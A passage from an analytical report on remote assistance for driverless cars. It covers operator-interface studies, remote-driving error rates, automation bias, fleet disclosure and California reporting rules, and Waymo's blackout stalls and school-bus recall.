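Remote help ranges from answering a single question to driving the car:

| Kind of help | What the person does | What the connection must carry |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a fact | Labels an object, for example as fixed, moving or harmless | Clear pictures, then one short answer |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | Picks a command such as "wait" | The same, plus live pictures while the car carries it out |
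| Choosing a path | Compares routes that the car has planned | The same, plus the planned routes |
| Drawing a path | Judges distances and gaps, and marks where the car should go | Pictures recent enough that the path is still clear |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates continuously | Constant video and commands with very little delay |

The kinds of help near the top leave more of the work to the car. If an assistant confirms that a truck is parked, for example, the car still has to plan a way round it. Researchers disagree about where assistance ends and remote driving begins. *Introducing ROADS* treats drawing a path as assistance because the car still controls its speed and avoids collisions, but a survey it cites counts drawing a path as remote driving.

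### Choosing a path or drawing one

The ROADS experiment compared three ways to guide cars through simulated road works on a three-lane road. Its 23 participants, who had no experience of remote control, chose from paths the car generated, placed waypoints for it to follow, or drew a path with the mouse. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through.

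| Method | Workload (out of 20) | Usability (out of 100) | Deviation from lane centre (summed score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an offered path | 6.1 | 82.5 | 96 |
| Placing waypoints | 8.0 | 65.2 | 132 |
| Drawing a path | 9.7 | 58.5 | 130 |

Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests as the number of cars increased, especially when they had to draw. Drawing took more work by design, because at the normal zoom level a car needed at least ten drawn sections to get through, compared with three choices of path.

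The simulation always offered at least one correct path, which favoured choosing a path over drawing one. A real car may request help because it has no good path to offer. The researchers therefore recommend path choice as the normal method, with waypoints as a backup.

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml (2026) compared three ways of giving remote help. Eighteen people watched films of six real road scenes and labelled the obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object, drew a path, or set waypoints. Labelling took an average of 28 seconds, drawing 34 and setting waypoints 36, but these differences could be due to chance. Overall workload was significantly lower for labelling, at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 21, compared with 6.9 for drawing and 6.2 for waypoints.

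The small saving in time suggests that much of the work is understanding the scene, regardless of the form of the answer. Some scenes, especially those with pedestrians or cyclists, took longer the first time people saw them. Everyone saw each scene three times, so the averages probably understate how long a new scene takes.

### Short commands

For *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a tablet interface for remote operators. The operator presses a command such as "bypass from left" or "wait", and the car works out the steering and braking. They showed it to 14 people over Zoom. Twelve had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop such systems. The participants clicked through prepared screens of a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road.

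All but one participant thought that guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable. On average, they rated the interface's usability 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), about the same as the benchmark from other products. One participant estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would need remote driving. At the busy junction, four participants preferred a steering wheel and pedals because they wanted to react at once if, for example, a motorcycle appeared.

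The participants also found some commands unclear. They did not know whether "progress slowly" would make the car move a fixed distance and stop or keep creeping forward. An operator who expects the car to stop could send it further into a junction than intended. Several participants said the video held their attention so strongly that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen.

Tener and Lanir did not measure time, errors or workload. They had expected commands to be faster than remote driving, but concluded that this was uncertain because the operator still has to watch until the manoeuvre is over. Their interface suggests commands based on why the car has stopped, so it relies on the car usually identifying the reason correctly. If the car misclassified a queue as an obstacle, the interface might put "bypass from left" at the top of the list.

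### Changing the planner's limits

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a remote operator adjusts the limits within which the car plans its path. These limits are a left boundary, a right boundary and the farthest point ahead that the car may reach. The operator moves one of them, the car plans a new path, and the operator approves it or tries again.

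They demonstrated this in two simulated scenes, without any test participants. In one, the car mistook smoke from a manhole for a solid obstacle:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car stops |
| 31 seconds | It requests help |
| 57 seconds | The operator moves the forward limit beyond the smoke |
| 61 seconds | The operator approves the new path |
| 78 seconds | The operator hands control back to the car |

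The car's 72-second delay included 25 seconds before it asked for help, because the system considers the car stuck after a stop of that length. This rule would cause needless requests in a long queue, and the researchers suggest a longer wait near traffic lights or in traffic jams. Like other rules based on detecting a stuck car, it also misses errors the car makes when it is overconfident.

The smoke example also shows how help can remove a safeguard. The operator allowed the car to plan a path through something its sensors had classed as an obstacle. If the obstacle had been solid and the operator had mistaken it for smoke, the forward limit would no longer have held the car back. Tener and Lanir suggest letting operators overrule the car about things like shadows and solid lane markings, but not about physical obstacles. That rule doesn't help when the operator has to judge whether the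 obstacle is physical.

### Joining a scene cold

A driver who has followed a truck for two minutes may have seen its brake lights or the queue in front of it, but a remote assistant who has just connected has seen neither. One of Tener and Lanir's participants described the operator as "landing from nowhere". Researchers call the missing knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what matters, and predicting what will happen next.

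*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) tested a seven-screen workplace with 34 people who had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for this job. The participants cleared a car to drive through a puddle, set waypoints around a parked vehicle, and chose a new route past a closed road. In some trials they also did a memory task, comparing each number they heard with the one before it or, in the harder version, the one two places back.

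| Request | Time to accept | Time to resolve | Time to resolve with the harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 7.1 s | 33.4 s | 34.0 s |
| Parked vehicle | 7.6 s | 50.8 s | 54.3 s |
| Closed road | 6.4 s | 46.3 s | 54.1 s |

People took about seven seconds longer with the harder memory task than with the easier one, but not significantly longer than with no memory task. Practice may have hidden some of the effect, because everyone first did the trials without a memory task.

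The researchers conclude that people gained enough situation awareness even with the extra task. But this conclusion relies on the participants' own ratings, and a person who has misread a scene may still feel well informed. An experimenter had also walked everyone through all three situations beforehand, so nobody joined an unfamiliar scene. The study did not measure whether the participants' decisions were correct.

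The times can still be applied to the earlier cost example, which assumed that an answer takes 30 seconds and costs 5. With the parked vehicle, about 58 seconds passed between request and solution. That delay would cost nearly 10 and raise the asking threshold from 0.0015 to about 0.002. Trained assistants with better tools may be faster.

*What is worse than a back seat driver*, a review of research on remote operation, finds that poor situation awareness, high workload and late intervention are recurring problems. It argues that some remote roles should be limited or avoided even where the technology works.

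### Delay

Network delay matters much less for advice than for remote driving, but the scene can change while the person is thinking. In the 51 seconds that people took to plan a way round the parked vehicle, an oncoming car at 30 mph would cover almost 700 metres. A road that was empty when the person started planning may have traffic on it when the answer arrives, so the car has to check again before it moves.

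Cummings and colleagues, cited in *Introducing ROADS*, argue that a person cannot safely take over a fast-moving car within seconds. This would limit remote driving to cars that are travelling below about 10 mph or have already pulled over. Remote drivers may also not notice when the delay gets longer, in which case they have no reason to slow down for it. Jernberg and Andersson studied whether people notice by having them drive a set course under different delays, without telling most of them about the delays, and then asking them to put the delays in order.

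### Errors in remote driving

The best field evidence comes from Vay, a company whose staff drive its cars remotely. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 14,292 km of driving in Las Vegas by 25 trainees, with a safety driver in each car. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's error, about once every 78 km. Common errors included braking late for signs and reacting late to other road users. Hans works for Vay.

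Most of these errors were minor. In 104 cases, the car committed a minor traffic violation or did something that made, or would have made, others react but not make an emergency manoeuvre. Only two errors carried a significant chance of damage. Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off, so experiments with beginners probably overstate the error rate of experienced remote drivers.

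At one intervention per 78 km, a remote driver would need correcting about once in 780 manoeuvres of 100 metres each. This rate is hardly comparable to the invented figure of one error in a thousand, though the numbers are close. The trainees drove mostly through ordinary traffic, in daylight and dry weather, on roads with limits of up to 35 mph, whereas a remote driver who takes over a stuck car has to deal with a difficult situation immediately.

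Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people, most of them students with little or no experience, steer a car-sized vehicle around a tight course marked with cones. Participants used camera images, a lidar picture, or both:

| Display | Time per lap | Collisions per lap | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 149 s | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Lidar | 168 s | 1.9 | 48.0 |
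| Both | 144 s | 1.6 | 34.6 |

The combined display was significantly faster and less demanding than lidar alone, but the differences in collisions were not significant. The researchers' conclusion that it "maximizes safety margins" therefore goes beyond their results. The collision rates also don't predict what would happen on a street, because the course was deliberately tight and the participants were beginners. But the study used a full-size vehicle, which is unusual. Only three of the eight earlier studies with real vehicles in the researchers' comparison list a number of participants, which was eight in each case.

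### Agreeing with the car

A remote assistant who sees the car's proposal before forming an opinion may just accept it. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for undue reliance on a machine. According to *In Automation We Trust* (2020), a paper about data analysis, not driving, this bias can lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people judged whether an automated car could handle a scene. Those whom the researchers had led to trust the car too much agreed with it more often than those led to distrust it, at every level of accuracy tested. Within each group, the car's accuracy did not affect how often people agreed. The participants took the role of drivers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in trained assistants.

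The remote-assistance experiments provide little evidence on this problem. ROADS always included a correct path. The workplace that Schrank and colleagues tested displayed a suggested action that was right in all three situations, so a person who accepted it without looking would have done well.

The effect on safety could be large. Suppose the car's proposal is wrong in ten requests out of 1,000, and assistants never replace a correct proposal with a wrong one. With the earlier costs of 5 for a request and 10,000 for an error, going ahead without help costs 100 on average. Asking costs 15 if assistants catch nine of the ten errors and 55 if they catch five. If they catch none, asking costs 105 and makes the car no safer.

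Remote operators can also intervene when they don't need to. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* tested a display that showed how long a car had been stationary and gave an alert after ten seconds. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions, perhaps because operators no longer had to guess whether a stop had become a problem. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman warns that remote safety drivers, who watch cars all day, may instead react slowly when a car goes wrong after a long quiet period.

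### Whether asking is always safer

These experiments are more useful for comparing interfaces than for measuring error rates. When the same people try three methods on the same task, a large difference between the methods is informative even if none of the participants is a professional. The error rates themselves are harder to apply to real remote assistance. Beginners probably make more mistakes than trained assistants, but their task was also easier because they worked in short sessions, on rehearsed scenes and often without any network delay.

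The samples are also too small to detect rare errors. Schrank and colleagues' participants handled 306 requests, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 error-free cases needed to show that a risk is below the asking threshold. Even if every answer had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as 1%.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that asking for help is always safer. None of these experiments shows that an assistant's answer is more reliable than the decision of a car whose risk of error is already very low. Real assistants also make mistakes, as in the wrong answer about a school bus.

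## What fleet figures show about how often cars need help

Companies log their cars' requests for help, so they could work out how often cars request help, how long the cars wait and how often the answers are right. They publish very little of this. Outsiders have to rely on staffing numbers, the counts California requires and crash statistics, none of which directly measures how often a car needs help.

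### The Markey investigation

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often remote sessions take place, per mile or per trip, and how many of them change what the car does. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

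Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day, but it declined to share the rate, which it treats as a trade secret. May Mobility also declined, saying that its rate changes quickly and that the numbers could mislead without a standard definition. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla left the question out of its reply.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo considers the raw number of requests "not material" to how well its system performs, since the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone responds. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, adds that a car that detects its limits and requests help is well designed, because otherwise it would freeze or proceed with unwarranted confidence. A high rate would not prove that the cars were unsafe, which is a reason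 to publish the rate with the detail needed to interpret it, much of which Waymo already has.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote help played a part. Motional reported none, Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and Tesla again did not answer. The answers would bear on h, the chance that a car goes wrong after getting help, which the experiments on remote operators could not measure. Waymo and Tesla seem to have relevant data. Waymo grades its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Tesla audits a random selection of help requests to check whether the operator acted correctly. Neither included the results in its letter.

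Markey's office also found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Among the companies that reported signal delays, average one-way delays reached about 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The office calls this spread a serious risk, but the 300-millisecond danger level it cites comes from research on remote driving. It acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous when assistants advise the car rather than drive it.

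Tesla's silence matters more than the others' because its operators may drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph. A single count of "interventions" could include both a one-second confirmation and a person steering the car out of a junction. Tesla said its two remote centres are in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many people work there. Zoox gave no staffing numbers either. Miller writes that the Chinese company WeRide, like Baidu, also uses remote operators who can drive. Advice and remote driving would need separate counts at Tesla, WeRide and Baidu.

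### What a staffing ratio allows

Waymo is the exception on staffing. Its figures for February 2026 show about 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Such a ratio only limits how much human time the cars can use, though people often take it as a sign of how independent the cars are.

Seventy assistants provide 70 hours of work per hour, which is 84 seconds for each car. At the earlier average of eight miles per car per hour, and with every assistant busy all the time, the fleet could make at most this many requests:

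| Assistant's time per request | Requests per car per hour | Miles between requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 minutes | 0.7 | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 0.3 | 28 |

The same ratio could therefore mean a request every mile or one every 28 miles. The true rate could also be far lower than any of these, because a company needs spare assistants for busy periods, as the earlier queue calculation showed. Some of the 70 assistants also do other work, such as checking whether a car is clean or dealing with the police after a collision.

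The cars could send even more requests than the table allows, because a request takes up no human time if the car withdraws it before an assistant opens it. If cars withdrew four in five requests this way, they could send five times as many as the table shows.

The earlier figure for Cruise was one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo's 70 assistants could keep up with that rate if each request took less than about 26 seconds at one every 2.5 miles, or 53 seconds at one every five miles. Waymo describes a typical interaction as lasting "only seconds", so we can't tell from the staffing ratio alone that its cars request help less often than Cruise's did.

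The ratio also goes out of date quickly. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October. With February's 70 assistants, that would be one assistant for every 57 to 64 cars, an apparent improvement of at least a third. However, Waymo may have hired more assistants by then.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public figures came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and operating driverless cars. Since 2014, it has required companies to report disengagements, times when a safety driver took over during testing because of a technical failure or another concern. The latest reports, which the DMV released with *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cover more than 9 million test miles.

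The DMV warns that it did not design its disengagement reports for comparing companies, though journalists and investors have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its safety drivers to take over early, will look worse. The reports also leave out driving under deployment permits, which companies need to charge for rides, so they contain little information about cars that already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

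In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it dropped these reports because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that the new rules were approved on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an article in the trade publication CCJ.

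A takeover counts as a system failure only if the test driver acts because a malfunction or degradation prevents the ADS from driving reliably. Excluding takeovers by nervous drivers is an improvement. But if the car mistakes a queue for a parked truck while every sensor and program works as designed, it is doubtful whether that is a malfunction. The new measure may therefore miss the errors that matter most in ambiguous situations.

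Immobilisations apply only to cars with no driver. The DMV's definition of manual intervention includes a person getting in to drive the car, or a remote driver moving one that has no steering wheel. A car that starts moving again after receiving advice may therefore not count.

Under the DMV's February proposal, a braking event had to reduce the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It also had to occur during testing on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, though double-parked trucks are most common on slower streets. Police officers can also issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices are the measure most likely to record an overconfident error, provided an officer sees it.

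### Stops that need outside help

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, uses a measure closer to a request for help, the stoppage event introduced earlier. In a stoppage event, a stopped car cannot proceed without outside help. The commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes both remote advice and someone coming to move the car as help. It does not count ordinary stops at lights, for other road users or for passengers.

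A stop must last at least 30 seconds to count towards fleet totals, and at least two minutes to require an individual report. Individual reports include whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a cycle lane, a crossing, a fire station or a railway, whether it had a passenger, how the stop ended, and how long staff took to arrive if they had to come.

Before the commission chose this definition, its staff proposed counting every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to count only cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand. San Francisco thought reporting every call for remote assistance could be useful, even if many calls were harmless. These definitions could have produced very different numbers for the same fleet on the same day.

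In a January 2026 filing, Waymo (2026) objected that the chosen definition also counts too much, because without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the help it received. For example, a car might stop behind a truck and request help to determine whether the truck is parked. An assistant answers after 130 seconds that the truck is in a queue, and the truck moves off ten seconds later. The car received help during a stop of more than two minutes, but it would have moved at the same moment without any.

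The objection is fair for such cases, but it is weaker when the car's programming makes it wait. Waymo acknowledges that its cars sometimes ask for confirmation at a dark traffic light and stay put until they get it. The assistant may only confirm what the car had already worked out correctly, but the car still can't move without the answer, and the drivers behind it lose as much time as they would if the answer had changed its plan. Companies could report confirmations and changes separately by recording the car's preferred plan before the answer arrives and counting how often the answer changes it.

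The measure also misses one of the two errors. A car that wrongly pulls out past a queue never stops, so it produces no stoppage event. A company could reduce its count by training its cars better, by hiring enough assistants to answer within 30 seconds, or by letting its cars take more risks.

These figures are only partly public. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many of its cars had stalled in the San Francisco power cut, citing trade secrets, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later, as the next section covers, but maintained that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

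### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Waymo told Markey that improvements to its system have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. Better driving would lower that number, but so would a higher threshold for requesting help or easier routes. For example, a fleet that starts to use motorways adds many miles with hardly any double-parked trucks.

A changed definition can also lower the rate. For the first three months of 2025, the utilities commission told companies to report individual stops of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. From April, they had to report only the stops where the car needed help. A company's count could therefore drop sharply from one quarter to the next even if its cars hadn't changed.

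Two figures for each type of situation would separate most of these explanations: requests per encounter and wrong actions per encounter. An encounter is one meeting with the situation, such as coming up behind a stopped truck, whether or not the car asks. In this invented example, the cars at first meet 2,000 stopped trucks in every 100,000 miles, and in each later row their requests per mile fall by half:

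| What changed | Requests per 100,000 miles | Requests per 1,000 encounters | Wrong actions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 100 | 4 |
| Better driving | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Higher asking threshold | 100 | 50 | 9 |
| Easier routes | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Only answered requests count | 100 | 50 | 4 |

The first column of numbers, the kind of figure companies mention, is the same in the last four rows. The easier routes show up in requests per encounter, and the higher threshold shows up in wrong actions. The last row is still ambiguous because a car that had learned to avoid needless requests could produce the same numbers. To rule that out, a company that changes its definition should publish both the old and new counts for a few months.

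Wrong actions are much harder to count than requests for help, because counting them takes random audits of the kind described earlier. Reviewers should count unsafe passes and needless waits separately, since a fall in one could hide a rise in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 9 wrong actions per 1,000 encounters, they would need to review about 4,000 encounters before the change and another 4,000 after it.

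### How many encounters without an error

For serious errors, the acceptable rate is much lower, and the sample has to be much larger. Suppose a car makes an error in a share p of its encounters with some situation. If the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is high, a long run without errors is unlikely. The highest p that still gives such a run a 5% chance is approximately

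p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n encounters without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. The earlier estimate that a risk of 0.0015 takes about 2,000 clean cases comes from the same formula.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without an error. If there is one error among them, the requirement rises to about 47,000. How long that takes depends on how common the situation is. At Waymo's four million miles a week:

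| The fleet meets the situation once every | Miles for 30,000 encounters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 miles | 1.5 million | Under 3 days |
| 10,000 miles | 300 million | 75 weeks |
| 1 million miles | 30 billion | 144 years |

Driving data for common situations is easy to collect but harder to check. An encounter counts as clean only if someone has confirmed that the car acted correctly. At a minute each, 30,000 reviews would take 500 hours, which a large company could easily manage.

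No fleet can collect enough encounters with rare situations. Even the 75 weeks in the second row is an optimistic estimate, because developers will change the software several times in that period. Evidence from an older version applies to the new one only if both behave alike in the situation being tested. The encounters are also not fully independent, because the cars share their software. Simulation can supply more encounters, within the limits described earlier.

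### A good average and a specific failure

Crash statistics draw on far more driving than any of these measures. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The injury figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles.

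On Waymo's safety page, the 95% reduction in the second result corresponds to 55 fewer crashes than estimated for human drivers, so the cars had only about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right. An 85% reduction would still be a large improvement.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, independently studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo was the only company the institute could assess, because the others don't publish their mileage.

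The overall figure combined very different results from different cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little driving data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Results could vary even more between types of situation, since one type can make up a much smaller share of the driving than one city does.

A car can fail at one rare task every time and still have an excellent average safety record. Suppose a certain makeshift signal appears once every million miles, and Waymo's cars always misread it. They would have misread it about 270 times in the period Waymo analysed. If one misreading in 50 injured somebody, the fault would account for about five of the 185 injury crashes. Correcting it completely would raise the overall reduction from 82% to about 82.5%.

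The crash record is much more informative about common situations. If the cars came up behind a stopped truck once every 50 miles, they did so about 5.4 million times. Even if all 185 injury crashes had happened in those encounters, only about one encounter in 29,000 would have led to an injury crash. This upper limit applies only to roads like those in the data, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

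These injury figures leave out errors that injure nobody, such as when the Waymo car passed a stopped school bus on an assistant's wrong advice, breaking a law that protects children. A stalled car may also harm someone without hitting them if it delays an ambulance.

The crash rates also come from cars that could request help at any time. If Waymo raised the threshold for requesting help, the record from 270 million miles would no longer describe its fleet. An increase in injury crashes might take months to detect. At one every 1.5 million miles, the fleet would have about 12 in an average month, and 15 in a month would be within normal variation.

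## Case reports of cars that waited too long and cars that wrongly went ahead

Reports of individual cases can sometimes show why a self-driving car failed, while fleet figures usually show only how often cars fail. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 all involve Waymo. This doesn't mean its cars are worse than other companies', because a fleet of thousands has more chances to fail and gets more public attention.

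### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January 2026, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But at some junctions, a car requested one of the confirmations described earlier and waited for the answer before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its much larger fleet.

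The filing gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| 3 PM | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 PM | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back |
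| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still out |

After 5 PM the cars waited longer for answers, as in the earlier queue calculation, but nothing in the filing suggests that they drove any worse. A needless confirmation does little harm if it takes a few seconds, so a company can let its cars request thousands of them without noticing a problem until most of the cars ask at once.

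The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, staff had to collect the car, which in some cases had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo cautions that not all the stops were at dark signals. Some may have had other causes, such as congestion, erratic drivers, or another stationary vehicle in front. If every stop had been at a dark signal, about 23% of the crossings would have involved such a stop. The true share is lower, but the filing doesn't show by how much.

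The 96% figure describes how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove away would count the same as one that moved after two minutes. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted and whether the cars had passengers, but Waymo gave no durations or passenger numbers.

### When stopping is the hazard

A car that waits behind a parked truck mainly delays people. In its questions to Waymo, the commission mentioned reports of cars that had stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions, where they can also delay a fire engine. Waymo declined to speculate about how its cars had affected emergency crews, but it knew of two cases in which first responders had switched off the automated driving system and moved the car themselves. Two is the minimum number of times crews were affected, because Waymo's records would not include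 a crew that lost a minute squeezing past a car or took another street.

*When Stopping Fails*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, reviews incidents that show this also happened outside the blackout. A stop meant to reduce risk takes emergency workers away from an emergency when they have to deal with the stalled car. In San Francisco, the police were already busy directing traffic at junctions without working lights.

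Suppose a car stopped in a junction has a one in 1,000 chance each minute of delaying an emergency vehicle, and that such a delay costs 100,000 on average. A minute of waiting then costs 110 instead of the earlier 10. If an answer takes ten minutes, the asking threshold rises from 0.0015 to about 0.11, so the car should clear the junction even at a risk that would normally be far too high. A car at the kerb blocks nobody, so it should still ask. For a car in the junction, pulling over at the first safe place may be better than either waiting or completing its planned manoeuvre. Waymo directed its cars to do this once it had suspended rides.

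On 20 December, Waymo's staff took almost an hour to suspend rides after requests about dark signals surged. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. Staff can now also mark a region as having lost power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The second change can reduce requests without making the cars less careful. A signal that looks dark may be lit, for instance when low sun keeps the car from seeing the light. Suppose this is true of one apparently dark signal in 100 on an ordinary day. The risk of treating a working light as a four-way stop is then well above the threshold of 0.0015, so the car should ask. If a blackout makes dark signals 50 times as common, only about one apparently dark signal in 5,000 is lit, and the car no longer needs to ask about the light.

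This works only while the information is right. If the power returns but the outage mark stays for another hour, the chance of a misread light goes back to one in 100 while the car still assumes one in 5,000. Knowing about the outage also doesn't help a car predict whether other drivers will take turns, or interpret the gestures of an officer in the junction.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue to address in the current rule-making, because the company had already found ways to prevent a repeat. This claim would be easier to assess if Waymo had published the number of requests and the waiting times.

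### The school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The cars' software has features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes moved off to clear the way because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

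A simple planner with invented numbers shows how a change in prediction can have this effect. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs such goals, but suppose it gives a penalty of 100 for passing a stopped school bus and 150 for blocking a priority vehicle. If the old software estimated a 20% chance that the car was blocking the bus, staying put had an expected penalty of 30, so the car stayed. If the new software estimated a 70% chance, staying had an expected penalty of 105, so the car went. A new release could therefore change what the car does without changing the rules about buses, and engineers who tested the new predictions only for average accuracy might miss the problem.

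The remedy changed the car's priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying still for a bus with its signals on. In the example, the car would no longer compare the two. It could still wrongly predict that the bus driver wanted to move, but that mistake would no longer make the car move. A fixed order like this can cause trouble when two priorities really conflict, as when an ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a bus.

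The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses, and the corrected software reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a legal record of a defect and its remedy, and no cars had to be brought in because they all already had the update.

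NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo passed a bus while students were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. The 12 citations span about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. The cars probably committed more violations than that, because a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation.

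School officials in Austin counted 19 cases of Waymo cars driving past school buses. They wrote in a letter, cited by The Robot Report, that one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the cases happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo had finished updating the cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since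 March.

Even if most of the incidents came after the update, that alone would not show that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles. In the following year it drove perhaps 150 million. If three-quarters of the incidents came after the update and NHTSA's count covers that whole year, the rate per mile fell by about 65%. But if the count ends in mid-January 2026, the periods before and after the update are about equally long, and the rate roughly tripled. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the total and the dates. The later incidents do show that cars kept passing school buses, whether for the same reason or others.

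### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later incidents had a cause that the recall did not address. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an Austin street to pick up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

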